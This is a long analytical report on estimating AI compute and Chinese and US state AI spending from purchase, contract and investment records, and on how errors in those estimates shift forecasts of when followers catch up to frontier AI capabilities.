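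The share of the chips used for the run affects the estimate most, and purchase records almost never include it. The 10% in the table comes from Pilz and colleagues, who found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The number of chips matters nearly as much when the analyst knows only the price, but hardly at all if the contract states a quantity. The share of rated speed has little effect, though it gets a lot of attention. Using Pilz and colleagues' 40% instead of 35% raises the result only to 3.1 × 10^24.

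Analysts can overestimate computing power by misreading product specifications. Nvidia usually quotes speeds that assume the chip can skip many calculations, an assumption that doubles the figure but rarely holds in training. An analyst who used the H100's advertised 8-bit speed, about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, would get four times the chip's 16-bit speed without skipping. Product names can also make chip counts ambiguous. One "GB200" contains two B200 chips, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 100,000 chips, though Epoch AI finds that it usually means 50,000.

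### What a purchase record leaves out

The owner of a machine may not be its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s and OpenAI 1.7 million, though both own very little of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership, so it would be a poor guide to which AI developer has the most computing. Users can also change long after the purchase. xAI trained its Grok 3 model on Colossus, but Epoch AI's list of record-breaking sites now names Anthropic as the machine's user.

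Purchase records also don't show whether the chips train models or answer customers' questions, and the split can change from year to year. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after a year in which research took the larger share. A chip's rated speed is also a better guide to its performance in training than in serving. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's rated speed but can match it when serving some models, because its memory is fast. Counting H20s in H100 equivalents would therefore understate their capacity to serve users.

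Chips also take time to go into service. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. A longer delay would lower the estimate of operating chips. Operating data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

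Some orders are never delivered. In April 2025, new American export controls blocked sales of the MI308, a chip AMD had designed for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. An analyst who had counted Chinese orders for the chip would have recorded purchases that did not happen. Revenue is therefore better evidence than orders, although it appears later.

Counts of the chips governments own miss the cloud capacity they rent. Pilz and colleagues' figure of about 15% for the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance, for example, excludes whatever governments rent from companies. A cloud contract names the agency, but outsiders usually can't tell which machines it uses or whether it is training models or running ordinary software. Installation delays matter little when the provider already has the machines, but more when it has to build a separate facility for secret work. Instead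 of cancelling an order, an agency may never place the orders that its umbrella contract allows.

Records of chip purchases also miss computing that armies rent. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found that Chinese military buyers increasingly rely on companies that sell computing as a service, so a search for chip purchases will find a shrinking share of the computing they use.

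A rental bill has one advantage for an estimator because it already combines the number of chips with the time they ran. If an agency pays $30 million for H100s at $3 per chip-hour (an invented price), it has bought 10 million chip-hours. That is enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 35% of rated speed, whether the agency used 1,000 chips for over a year or 10,000 for six weeks. This estimate works only if the bill lists AI chips separately from storage and ordinary servers.

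## Estimating Chinese state spending on AI

China has no equivalent of USAspending.gov for AI. The government publishes no total for AI spending, and it pays for AI through ministries, the army, cities, state-backed venture capital funds called guidance funds, and state-owned companies. An analyst has to estimate the spending through each channel from a different source, then combine the estimates without counting the same money twice.

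| Channel | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Central research funds | Finance ministry totals; descriptions of many projects | The AI share; budgets for most individual projects |
| Military purchases | Some contract awards and requests for bids | Classified contracts; how the equipment budget divides |
| Local subsidies and computing vouchers | Announced schemes and their maximum value | How much companies claimed |
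| Guidance funds | Targets, some deals, company ownership records | How much many funds raised |
| State-owned firms | Accounts of listed companies | The AI share of their spending |

Some cities issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting AI computing. Suppose a city announces 100 million yuan of vouchers and companies use 40 million. The city has spent 40 million, but outsiders usually see only the announced figure. If companies use the vouchers at a state-owned data centre, an analyst who adds the vouchers to the cost of building the centre counts some of the money twice.

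### Public research money

China's finance ministry reported 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of government research and development spending for 2018 but gave no figure for AI. In the CSET study *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated the AI share from two programmes that publish project descriptions.

The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Grants with AI terms in their titles or abstracts made up 3.1% of the grant money. The foundation's own figures for its main programme put the share at 1.2% for AI alone, or 3.2% with automation included. Applying a range of 1% to 3% to all basic research spending gives $90 million to $290 million.

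Applied research and development received nearly six times as much money. Acharya and Arnold read 594 sub-projects in funding calls from the National Key R&D Programmes. Of these, 22 met a strict definition of AI, and 85 met a broader one that included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold split each programme's money equally among them, which put the AI share between 3% and 13%. They lowered the upper estimate to 10% because many of the projects that met only the broader definition probably spent most of their money on hardware.

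The result, $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion, is about 95% of their civilian estimate. It depends on calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4% of the spending they applied the percentages to.

Military AI spending is even harder to estimate. The ministry's science total included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not attribute to any budget line. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60% went to research and development, and that 1% to 10% of the research and development money was for AI, which gives at most $2.7 billion. Their low estimate isn't a true minimum, because it also assumes that all the unattributed money was military.

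Their total for 2018 is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, which they ask readers to treat as only an order of magnitude. That was precise enough to test a popular claim about Chinese spending. In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said that China would spend at least $70 billion on AI systems by 2020, and commentators often treated this as public research money. But $70 billion is more than the government's entire reported civilian research budget for 2018.

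### Army contracts

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) estimates that the Chinese army spends about $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET analysts searched the titles of 18,354 public contracts that Chinese military units and defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. They found 523 that matched at least one of 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the contracts, and the analysts applied that share to the army's $86 billion equipment budget.

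CSET presents the $1.6 billion as a minimum, but it calculated the figure by applying AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, to the equipment budget. The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total, so nearly all of the $1.6 billion is extrapolation. The result also depends on whose contracts the analyst counts. The army's service branches awarded only a fifth of the contracts, and about one in 20 of theirs involved AI. Applying the branches' AI share to the equipment budget gives $4.3 billion.

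CSET also treats the $1.6 billion and Acharya and Arnold's $2.7 billion as the ends of a range for military AI spending. One covers equipment and the other research, so they should overlap little and an analyst could add them.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 using several hundred Chinese keywords and a language model. A person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The 2,090 notices with a price total $535.5 million. If the others had the same average price, the total would be about $730 million over two years, or $365 million a year, still far below $1.6 billion a year.

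McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compared only May to December in each year. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249 (they report 16%), and the value of the notices rose 12.5%. These figures can't be compared with the 2020 data to measure growth, because the newer study used a much longer keyword list and a definition that includes hardware that "may incorporate" AI.

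Requests for bids describe in more detail what the Chinese military wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used thousands of them to study its priorities. Like the American notices on SAM.gov, these requests are weak evidence of spending.

### The $184 billion from guidance funds

In a typical guidance fund, a central or local government puts in money and invites other investors to join. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,863 of these funds. The funds invested 73% of their money through other funds, so the researchers traced ownership through up to four layers until they reached a company that made or sold something. They found $184 billion invested in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

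The researchers classified a company as AI if its registered business description contained one of 13 terms, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". That rule selects 1.4 million companies. All the money invested in these companies counts as AI investment, including money invested in a factory-equipment maker that lists automation among its activities.

Part of the money may not have come from the government. Acharya and Arnold describe funds in which the state pledges a small amount and seeks much more from other investors, while Beraja and colleagues write that the state supplies most of the money. Many of the other investors are state-owned companies and banks, so the state's share depends on whether an analyst counts them as part of the state.

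It is also unclear how much of the money the funds spent. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion total for all industries as money "invested" in one place and as the funds' "total capital" in another. Ownership records can also overstate payments, because shareholders in China have often registered capital that they had promised but not yet paid.

Stanford HAI mentions the $184 billion to explain why its figure of $12.4 billion for private Chinese AI investment in 2025 probably understates China's total. The $184 billion covers 24 years, so the 15-to-1 ratio between the two figures overstates how much the state invests relative to private investors. Spread evenly, the state total comes to $7.7 billion a year. If the funds invested all of it after 2014, as Beraja and colleagues' finding of steady growth since 2015 roughly suggests, the average is about $20 billion a year. Stanford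 HAI's private total for 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion, or about $10 billion a year. State funds may therefore have invested between somewhat less than and about twice as much as private investors per year.

Adding the state and private totals would count some deals twice. State and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the AI companies, and those companies account for 52% of the state funds' AI portfolio. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that state investors have led some of the sector's largest financing rounds. A deal database that lists such a round may include the state's money in its private total.

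Fund announcements are less reliable than either total. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. Acharya and Arnold cite reports that guidance funds had raised no more than a third of their targets by late 2018, and they note that most funds are meant to invest over as long as ten years. If the new fund raised a third of its target, invested it over ten years, and put 23% into AI, the share Beraja and colleagues found for earlier funds, it would invest about $1 billion a year in AI.

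### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates are much larger because they include data centres. According to Tech Wire Asia (2025), Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China's AI capital expenditure would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies.

*How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) reports that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected companies to invest 490 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in AI in 2025. This is not a purely private total, because it includes the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls. Adding it to Bank of America's $56 billion gives $126 billion, which is 29% to 50% more than Bank of America's total for the whole country. If the $56 billion also covers the telecoms operators, the sum counts their spending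 twice.

Other forecasts differ because they cover different spending. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) covers investment by companies, so it doesn't belong in a state total. Capital Group, an investment firm, puts all capital expenditure by major Chinese technology companies at $57 billion in 2025 and $118 billion in 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). According to the same article, officials were reportedly still considering a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan in AI data centres over five years, or nearly $60 billion a year. The plan was not yet a budget request.

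CICC, a Chinese investment bank, put private and state AI spending in China "in recent years" at $165 billion, compared with $563 billion in the United States (reported in The Star, *China wants chips, US needs power*, 2026). The $165 billion figure has no start date, so readers can't convert it into a yearly rate or add it to another estimate.

Bank of America's forecast is the most useful of these for estimating state spending because it gives a separate figure for the government. But it was made halfway through the year, and the $56 billion it labels "government" could include state-owned companies and state bank loans as well as budget money.

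### Records that have become harder to open

Foreign researchers have lost access to several of the sources behind these estimates. Bloomberg (2023) reported that users outside mainland China could no longer open the company registry in Wind, a Chinese financial data service, though they could still use its other data. Qichacha, a company database, began asking for a Chinese phone number, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* lists procurement documents and patents among the records that authorities had restricted.

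American research may have contributed to the restrictions. *China clamps down on access to public data* (McFall, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were partly a response to US think tanks' work on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian companies. Users abroad also lost access to Tianyancha, the database that Beraja and colleagues used to trace ownership. Researchers outside China may therefore struggle to extend the $184 billion series past 2023.

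Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested access to all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad. About 10% deliberately blocked foreign visitors, and most of the other failures came from slow networks and poor infrastructure. A page that fails to load is therefore weak evidence of secrecy, and it may load later or from another country.

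When researchers lose access to contract notices, recorded spending can fall even as actual spending rises. Suppose real spending on AI contracts grows 10%, from 1,000 million to 1,100 million yuan, while the share of notices that a researcher can find falls from 80% to 60%. The recorded total would fall 17.5%, from 800 million to 660 million yuan.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using only websites they could open in every year. This underestimates the level of spending, and the remaining sites may not be typical because the blocked ones cluster in certain provinces and cities. But the estimated growth rate will usually be more accurate. Researchers can also track AI's share of all notices on those sites. If AI notices and notices for office furniture both fall by 30%, disclosure has probably changed more than AI spending has.

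Saved copies of notices also matter because officials may remove or edit the originals. Brussee describes officials removing documents about Xinjiang and later restoring them without the sensitive parts. A researcher who downloads old notices again in 2026 may find fewer than were there in 2021, which would make early spending look too low and later growth too fast.

Some information remains available. McFaul and colleagues collected their notices from 2023 and 2024, after the restrictions began. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes firms, such as the Dutch company Datenna, that sell data on Chinese companies. Switching to a commercial supplier partway through a series can create a jump, so the analyst should collect data from both sources for at least one year.

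### Combining the channels into a range

No single year has data for every channel, so the range below describes a typical year between 2018 and 2023. The estimate for civilian purchases starts from Beraja and colleagues' figure of $5.6 billion a year for government AI procurement. The analyst's own assumptions are that AI might make up only half the value of contracts counted in full, and that half of research money might also be counted as purchases when universities and institutes buy equipment through tenders.

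| Channel | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | $1.7bn | $5.7bn | Acharya and Arnold's range for 2018 |
| Military research | $0.1bn | $2.7bn | Low: a third of the unexplained money was military, and 1% of its research was AI |
| Military purchases | $0.3bn | $4.3bn | Low: prices on public notices; high: 5% of the equipment budget |
| Civilian purchases | $2.8bn | $5.6bn | Low: half of the published figure |
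| Guidance funds | $2.0bn | $20.0bn | Low: Acharya and Arnold's lower figure for 2018; high: $184 billion over nine years |
| Overlap between research and purchases | −$0.9bn | $0 | Low: half of research money reappears |
| Total | $6.0bn | $38.3bn | |

The table leaves out local subsidies, vouchers and spending by state-owned companies, because no reliable figures exist for them in these years. It also excludes private investment. If a government buys shares in an AI company and later buys its software, both payments belong in the total because they are for different things.

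Adding up the low figures and the high figures separately gives a wide range. This range is safer than a narrower one because a broad definition of AI raises the estimates in every row at once. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and a standard calculation would narrow the range to about $13 billion to $32 billion.

Guidance funds account for more than half of the width of the estimate's range. An analyst with a week to improve the estimate should therefore identify the companies that received the largest investments in the $184 billion and check what they do.

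The range is low enough to reject a claim that the Chinese state spent $100 billion a year on AI in this period, unless state-owned companies supplied most of the money. It does not show whether China's government outspent America's. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* judged in 2025 that Chinese government funding probably exceeded that of US federal and state governments. The range supports that judgement if it includes guidance funds and is compared with the $5.9 billion in US federal contracts and grants that Stanford HAI found for 2024. Without guidance funds, the Chinese range is $4.0 billion to $18.3 billion, which extends below the US figure, and that figure may itself be too low.

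### Do outside estimates run too high or too low?

The case that these estimates are too low is strongest for the army and local governments. None of the counts include classified contracts, and WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, found that military buyers increasingly disguise their chip purchases. Market exchange rates also understate what Chinese spending buys domestically. China's economy is about twice as large when adjusted for local prices, so a research budget that mostly pays Chinese salaries buys more than its dollar value suggests, though this adjustment does not apply to imported chips.

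The argument that estimates of Chinese state AI spending are too high is strongest for guidance funds. Acharya and Arnold warn that the promised money often never arrives, that funds favour established companies and industrial parks, and that some capital sits idle. Loose citation can also inflate estimates. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most closer to $10 billion. Beraja and colleagues cite the study as giving "up to" $10 billion, which readers could easily repeat as the estimate.

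Spending totals don't show how much money is wasted. Beraja and colleagues found that AI companies with state funding increased their software output by around 500% after the investment, more than privately funded companies did, though from a much lower starting level. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that redundant state projects are acceptable because China otherwise risks investing too little in AI. A project that duplicates another still belongs in a spending total, but a forecaster should not assume that it adds AI capability in proportion to its cost.

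## What the errors do to forecasts of how AI capabilities spread

The range for Chinese state spending on AI, $6.0 billion to $38.3 billion a year, is too wide to show whether China's government outspent America's. A forecaster may instead want to know how long a Chinese lab, a smaller firm or another government will take to match a system with some new ability first built by an American company. Errors in spending affect this estimate less than they affect the spending total, because the resources behind AI grow so fast. A sixfold error in spending moves the estimated date by eight months to three years, depending on which resource is growing.

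### From a budget to a date

Forecasts of how AI capabilities spread often start with spending. The forecaster estimates how many chips the money buys, how much training compute those chips provide, what level of capability that compute can produce, and finally when the follower will reach the leader's level.

Suppose the leader used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its model, and another government's recorded purchases imply that it could use 5 × 10^24, a tenth as much. Each step in converting purchases into operations adds error. The contract count may have missed half the spending, and the assumed price per chip may be three times too high. These errors multiply, so together they would make the estimate six times too low.

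The time needed to close the gap is:

years to catch up = ln(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ ln g

Here g is the yearly growth factor of the follower's compute. With g at 2.5, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found for the largest AI supercomputers, the tenfold gap closes in ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years. If the follower really has k times as much compute as the forecaster thinks, it catches up sooner by:

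shift in years = ln k ÷ ln g

The size of the gap does not affect how far an error moves a forecast, so the same error moves forecasts for 2027 and 2035 by the same number of years.

A realistic value for k is 5.7, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates of AI's share of US patents in 2019 (17% and 3%). Either estimate could serve as an AI share coefficient. At 2.5-fold growth, an error of that size shifts the date by 1.9 years, so the follower in the example could catch up in seven months or in more than four years, depending on the direction of the error. At 13-fold growth, the shift is only 0.7 years.

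These figures apply to matching a fixed level, such as today's best model. The date of overtaking a leader who is also growing is much harder to forecast, because g becomes the ratio of the two growth rates. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A twofold error in either company's spending would move the date when Anthropic passes OpenAI by 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)).

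### Constant, drifting and uneven errors

A search that finds the same 40% of the money every year gives the right growth rate. It also gives the right catch-up date if the forecaster measured the leader with the same search, but forecasters seldom have two such figures. If they compare the 40% count of a government's contracts with a company's audited computing bill, they underestimate the government's spending by a factor of 2.5. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the forecast catch-up date is one year late.

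An error that changes over time is worse because it creates false growth. Suppose a government's AI spending is flat, but a search's recall rises from 30% to 60% in two years. Measured spending doubles, which looks like growth of 41% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect the government to close a tenfold gap in 6.6 years, but with flat spending it would never close the gap.

False growth also distorts forecasts from a series that is really growing, and the error in years increases with the size of the gap being forecast. If compute truly grows 2.5-fold a year and drifting recall multiplies that by 1.41, the forecaster sees 3.5-fold growth. A tenfold gap appears to close in 1.8 years instead of 2.5, and a hundredfold gap in 3.6 years instead of 5.

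In the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, China's share of recorded supercomputer capacity rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. They are unsure whether the rise was real or came from the dataset's low coverage. They estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity, and a rise in coverage from 10% to 20% would by itself double China's recorded total. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2022 would have expected China to hold half of the recorded capacity by about 2023.

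Forecasts can also be wrong because of the unit used to measure computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips have faster memory and better connections. If both rates continued, a forecast of agent capacity based on chip speeds would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year and about three after two, even with a perfect count of the chips.

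When a search finds a larger share of one country's AI spending than another's, the error distorts forecast catch-up dates as well as rankings. If the search finds 90% of the leader's spending and 30% of the follower's, the ratio between the two appears three times as large as it is, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the forecast catch-up date is 1.2 years too late. For China, the difference in recall is probably also widening, because foreign researchers have lost access to some of the records. A forecaster would then underestimate both China's position and how fast it is advancing.

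### The 2030 projections so far

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from March 2025 to the end of the decade. If those trends held, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s. Its hardware would cost $200 billion and its buildings about $90 billion more. It would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

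Their intermediate projection for June 2026 can already be compared with the Memphis data centre that held the record for computing capacity that month, which Epoch AI describes in *Colossus 2*.

| | Projected for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100 equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| Chips | 300,000 | about 440,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW, excluding cooling |
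| Cost | $14bn, hardware only | $35.8bn, including the site |

The real machine had more than twice the projected capacity. By the formula, a 2.2-fold error at 2.5-fold annual growth corresponds to a timing error of about ten months, and the projection did not reach 1 million H100 equivalents until June 2027. The growth rate for company-owned machines alone, 2.7-fold a year, would have given about 700,000 H100 equivalents, still well short.

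The cost row is the weakest comparison. The cost figures cover different things, and the $35.8 billion comes from Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt, so it adds no evidence beyond the power row. The two sources also define an H100 equivalent differently, one by 16-bit speed and the other by 8-bit speed, but this should make little difference for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

The projection was too low partly because the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record-holding sites since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year. When it randomly varied the data to reflect measurement error, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Starting from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in June 2026, those rates give between 31 million and about 740 million in June 2030. An error in the size of one record site matters much less. Epoch AI expects its size estimates to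 be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and a 1.3-fold error moves the date by less than three months.

Growth has also been uneven. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a group of much larger sites would bring growth back to trend. The largest of these, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, more than the 3 million that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2028. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected on its Colossus 2 page that the site would have 1.8 million by early 2027, which would shorten the lull considerably.

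Construction plans don't reliably predict capacity either. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed it at 946 megawatts, the same as in June.

The 9-gigawatt projection remains untested. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing in the second quarter of 2028, close to the 2 gigawatts projected for that June. Two more yearly doublings would reach 9 gigawatts, but no tracked site has plans on that scale. Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint, leading companies to spread training runs over several locations. If that happens, the largest single site will become a poorer measure of the largest possible training run.

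The money looks more attainable, since the four biggest American spenders expected capital expenditure of more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, over twice the cost of the projected 2030 machine and its buildings.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

All these projections concern hardware. A forecaster still has to estimate what the hardware trained, and recent disclosures suggest that outsiders' estimates have often been too high.

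In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data that AI developers rarely release about their models. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also reports that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years.

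*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports, citing a clarification from an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through graded attempts at tasks. Forecasters therefore can't explain the low number by assuming that it excludes this stage.

In the same discussion, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess about how much computation Anthropic used to first train its Claude Opus 4 models. The earlier guess was about 3 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to the work of 50,000 H100s, and the new one was about 25,000 H100s. The original estimate depended on assumptions about the model's size, how efficiently the chips ran and what Anthropic earned from serving it, and several of these may have been wrong. Part of the revision concerned whether the training used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov also noted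 that the word "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

An earlier correction concerned Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic contacted after publication to say that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The overestimates affect published forecasts. Epoch AI used public estimates of training compute to project that around 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If all those estimates were four times too high, and the compute in the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, each total would be reached nearly a year later than projected. If only the estimates for Anthropic's models were too high, the delay would be much shorter.

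The budget needed to match a frontier model is also smaller than forecasters assumed. By the earlier arithmetic for H100s, 10^26 operations takes about 37,000 chips running for 90 days. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost around $240 million. That figure excludes researchers' pay and the many experiments that come before a final run, but many governments and large companies could afford it. The rental cost is also well under 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, so a forecaster who assumed the company's whole computing bill went to one training run would greatly overestimate the model's size.

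Even exact figures for training compute would not show how capable a model is. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference in both cases.

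Measures of AI capability can also improve sharply without a matching jump in spending data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres shows no comparable jump. Other measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. The loss figures come from a single test set, drawn from OpenAI's own code, so they may exaggerate the general improvement. Even if they do, forecasters could not have predicted the acceleration from spending data.

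### When the cost of an ability falls

Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this reduction at about sixfold a year, somewhat higher than earlier estimates. If a follower can use these improvements, its effective compute grows about sixfold a year even on a flat budget. With its chips also growing 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

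The cost of using a model has also fallen quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, but the rate varies a lot. In January 2025 a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later the same score cost 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

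Faster growth makes an error in spending matter less:

| What changes each year | Factor | Shift from a twofold error | Shift from a 5.7-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest machines | 1.9 | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
| Capacity of the largest machines | 2.5 | 0.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency, with capacity flat | 6 | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Capacity and efficiency together | 15 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
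| Cost of using a model with a given score | 13 | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

The last row concerns when a follower can afford to use an ability that someone else has built, while the first four concern when it can build a comparable model itself. A hospital or a small government usually cares about the cost of use. A forecast that applied the 13-fold rate to rival developers would be based on the cost of using a model rather than the cost of building one.

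The efficiency rows depend on whether the follower learns new methods. Some methods spread through papers, staff who change employers and models that anyone can download, while others stay secret for years. In the example with the tenfold gap, a follower with full access to new methods catches up in about ten months, and one with no access needs 2.5 years. This 20-month difference is nearly as large as the effect of a 5.7-fold error in spending. Budget and contract records would not help a forecaster choose between the two cases.

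Measured efficiency also depends on the starting model. If a company trains a model wastefully, the next developer to match it will appear to have made a great advance. The saving still counts in a forecast of when followers will catch up with that model, but it does not measure how fast the best developers improve their methods.

### AI that costs a dollar

Some AI spreads with almost no recorded spending. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for the same price, and Google charged 47 cents for its Gemini package.

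If two dozen agencies took up OpenAI's offer, they would pay $24 in total, and hundreds of thousands of officials could gain access to a leading AI model. Reported obligations would barely change, and might not change at all, because purchases that small usually go unreported. A forecaster who inferred the government's use of AI from its spending would conclude that use had hardly grown.

The error could reverse later. Vendors usually offer such prices to win customers, and when an agency renews at a commercial rate, recorded spending may jump from $1 to millions of dollars while officials use the same product as before. This drifting error would be especially misleading because the count would show rapid growth in the year after the real growth took place.

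Spending records capture even less of the use of open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests. A firm or a military unit could install one on computers it already owns without creating any AI purchase record. Developers may tune small models to do well on popular tests, so the lag on real work is probably longer.

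### What spending still rules out

Spending data remain useful for judging who can build the largest systems. Kaplan, whose figures are the strongest evidence against a close link between compute and capability, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending supports this. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as You reports. It presumably would have spent less if better algorithms were a cheap substitute. Part of that money pays for serving customers, but researchers also need chips to find better algorithms.

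Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes the stronger claim that compute scaling is the key to AI progress. Kaplan's disclosure contradicts this less directly than it might seem, because the claim covers compute for both training and running models, and a company can advance by spending more on experiments while its final training runs stay modest. But forecasters can no longer assume that the developer with the biggest training run has the best model.

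Few data centres have held the capacity record since August 2024, and all of them belonged to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The first four also lead in capital expenditure. Governments have fallen well behind. Pilz and colleagues found that the most powerful public AI supercomputer in March 2025, El Capitan in California, cost about $600 million and had 22% of the performance of xAI's first Colossus, which cost an estimated $7 billion.

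China's position also fits its access to hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18% of its power for computing, because Huawei has to use its own, less efficient chips there. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, but has only 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have about 26 times as much capacity. Chinese sites may be harder to find than American ones, but a hidden site would have to be very large to change the comparison.

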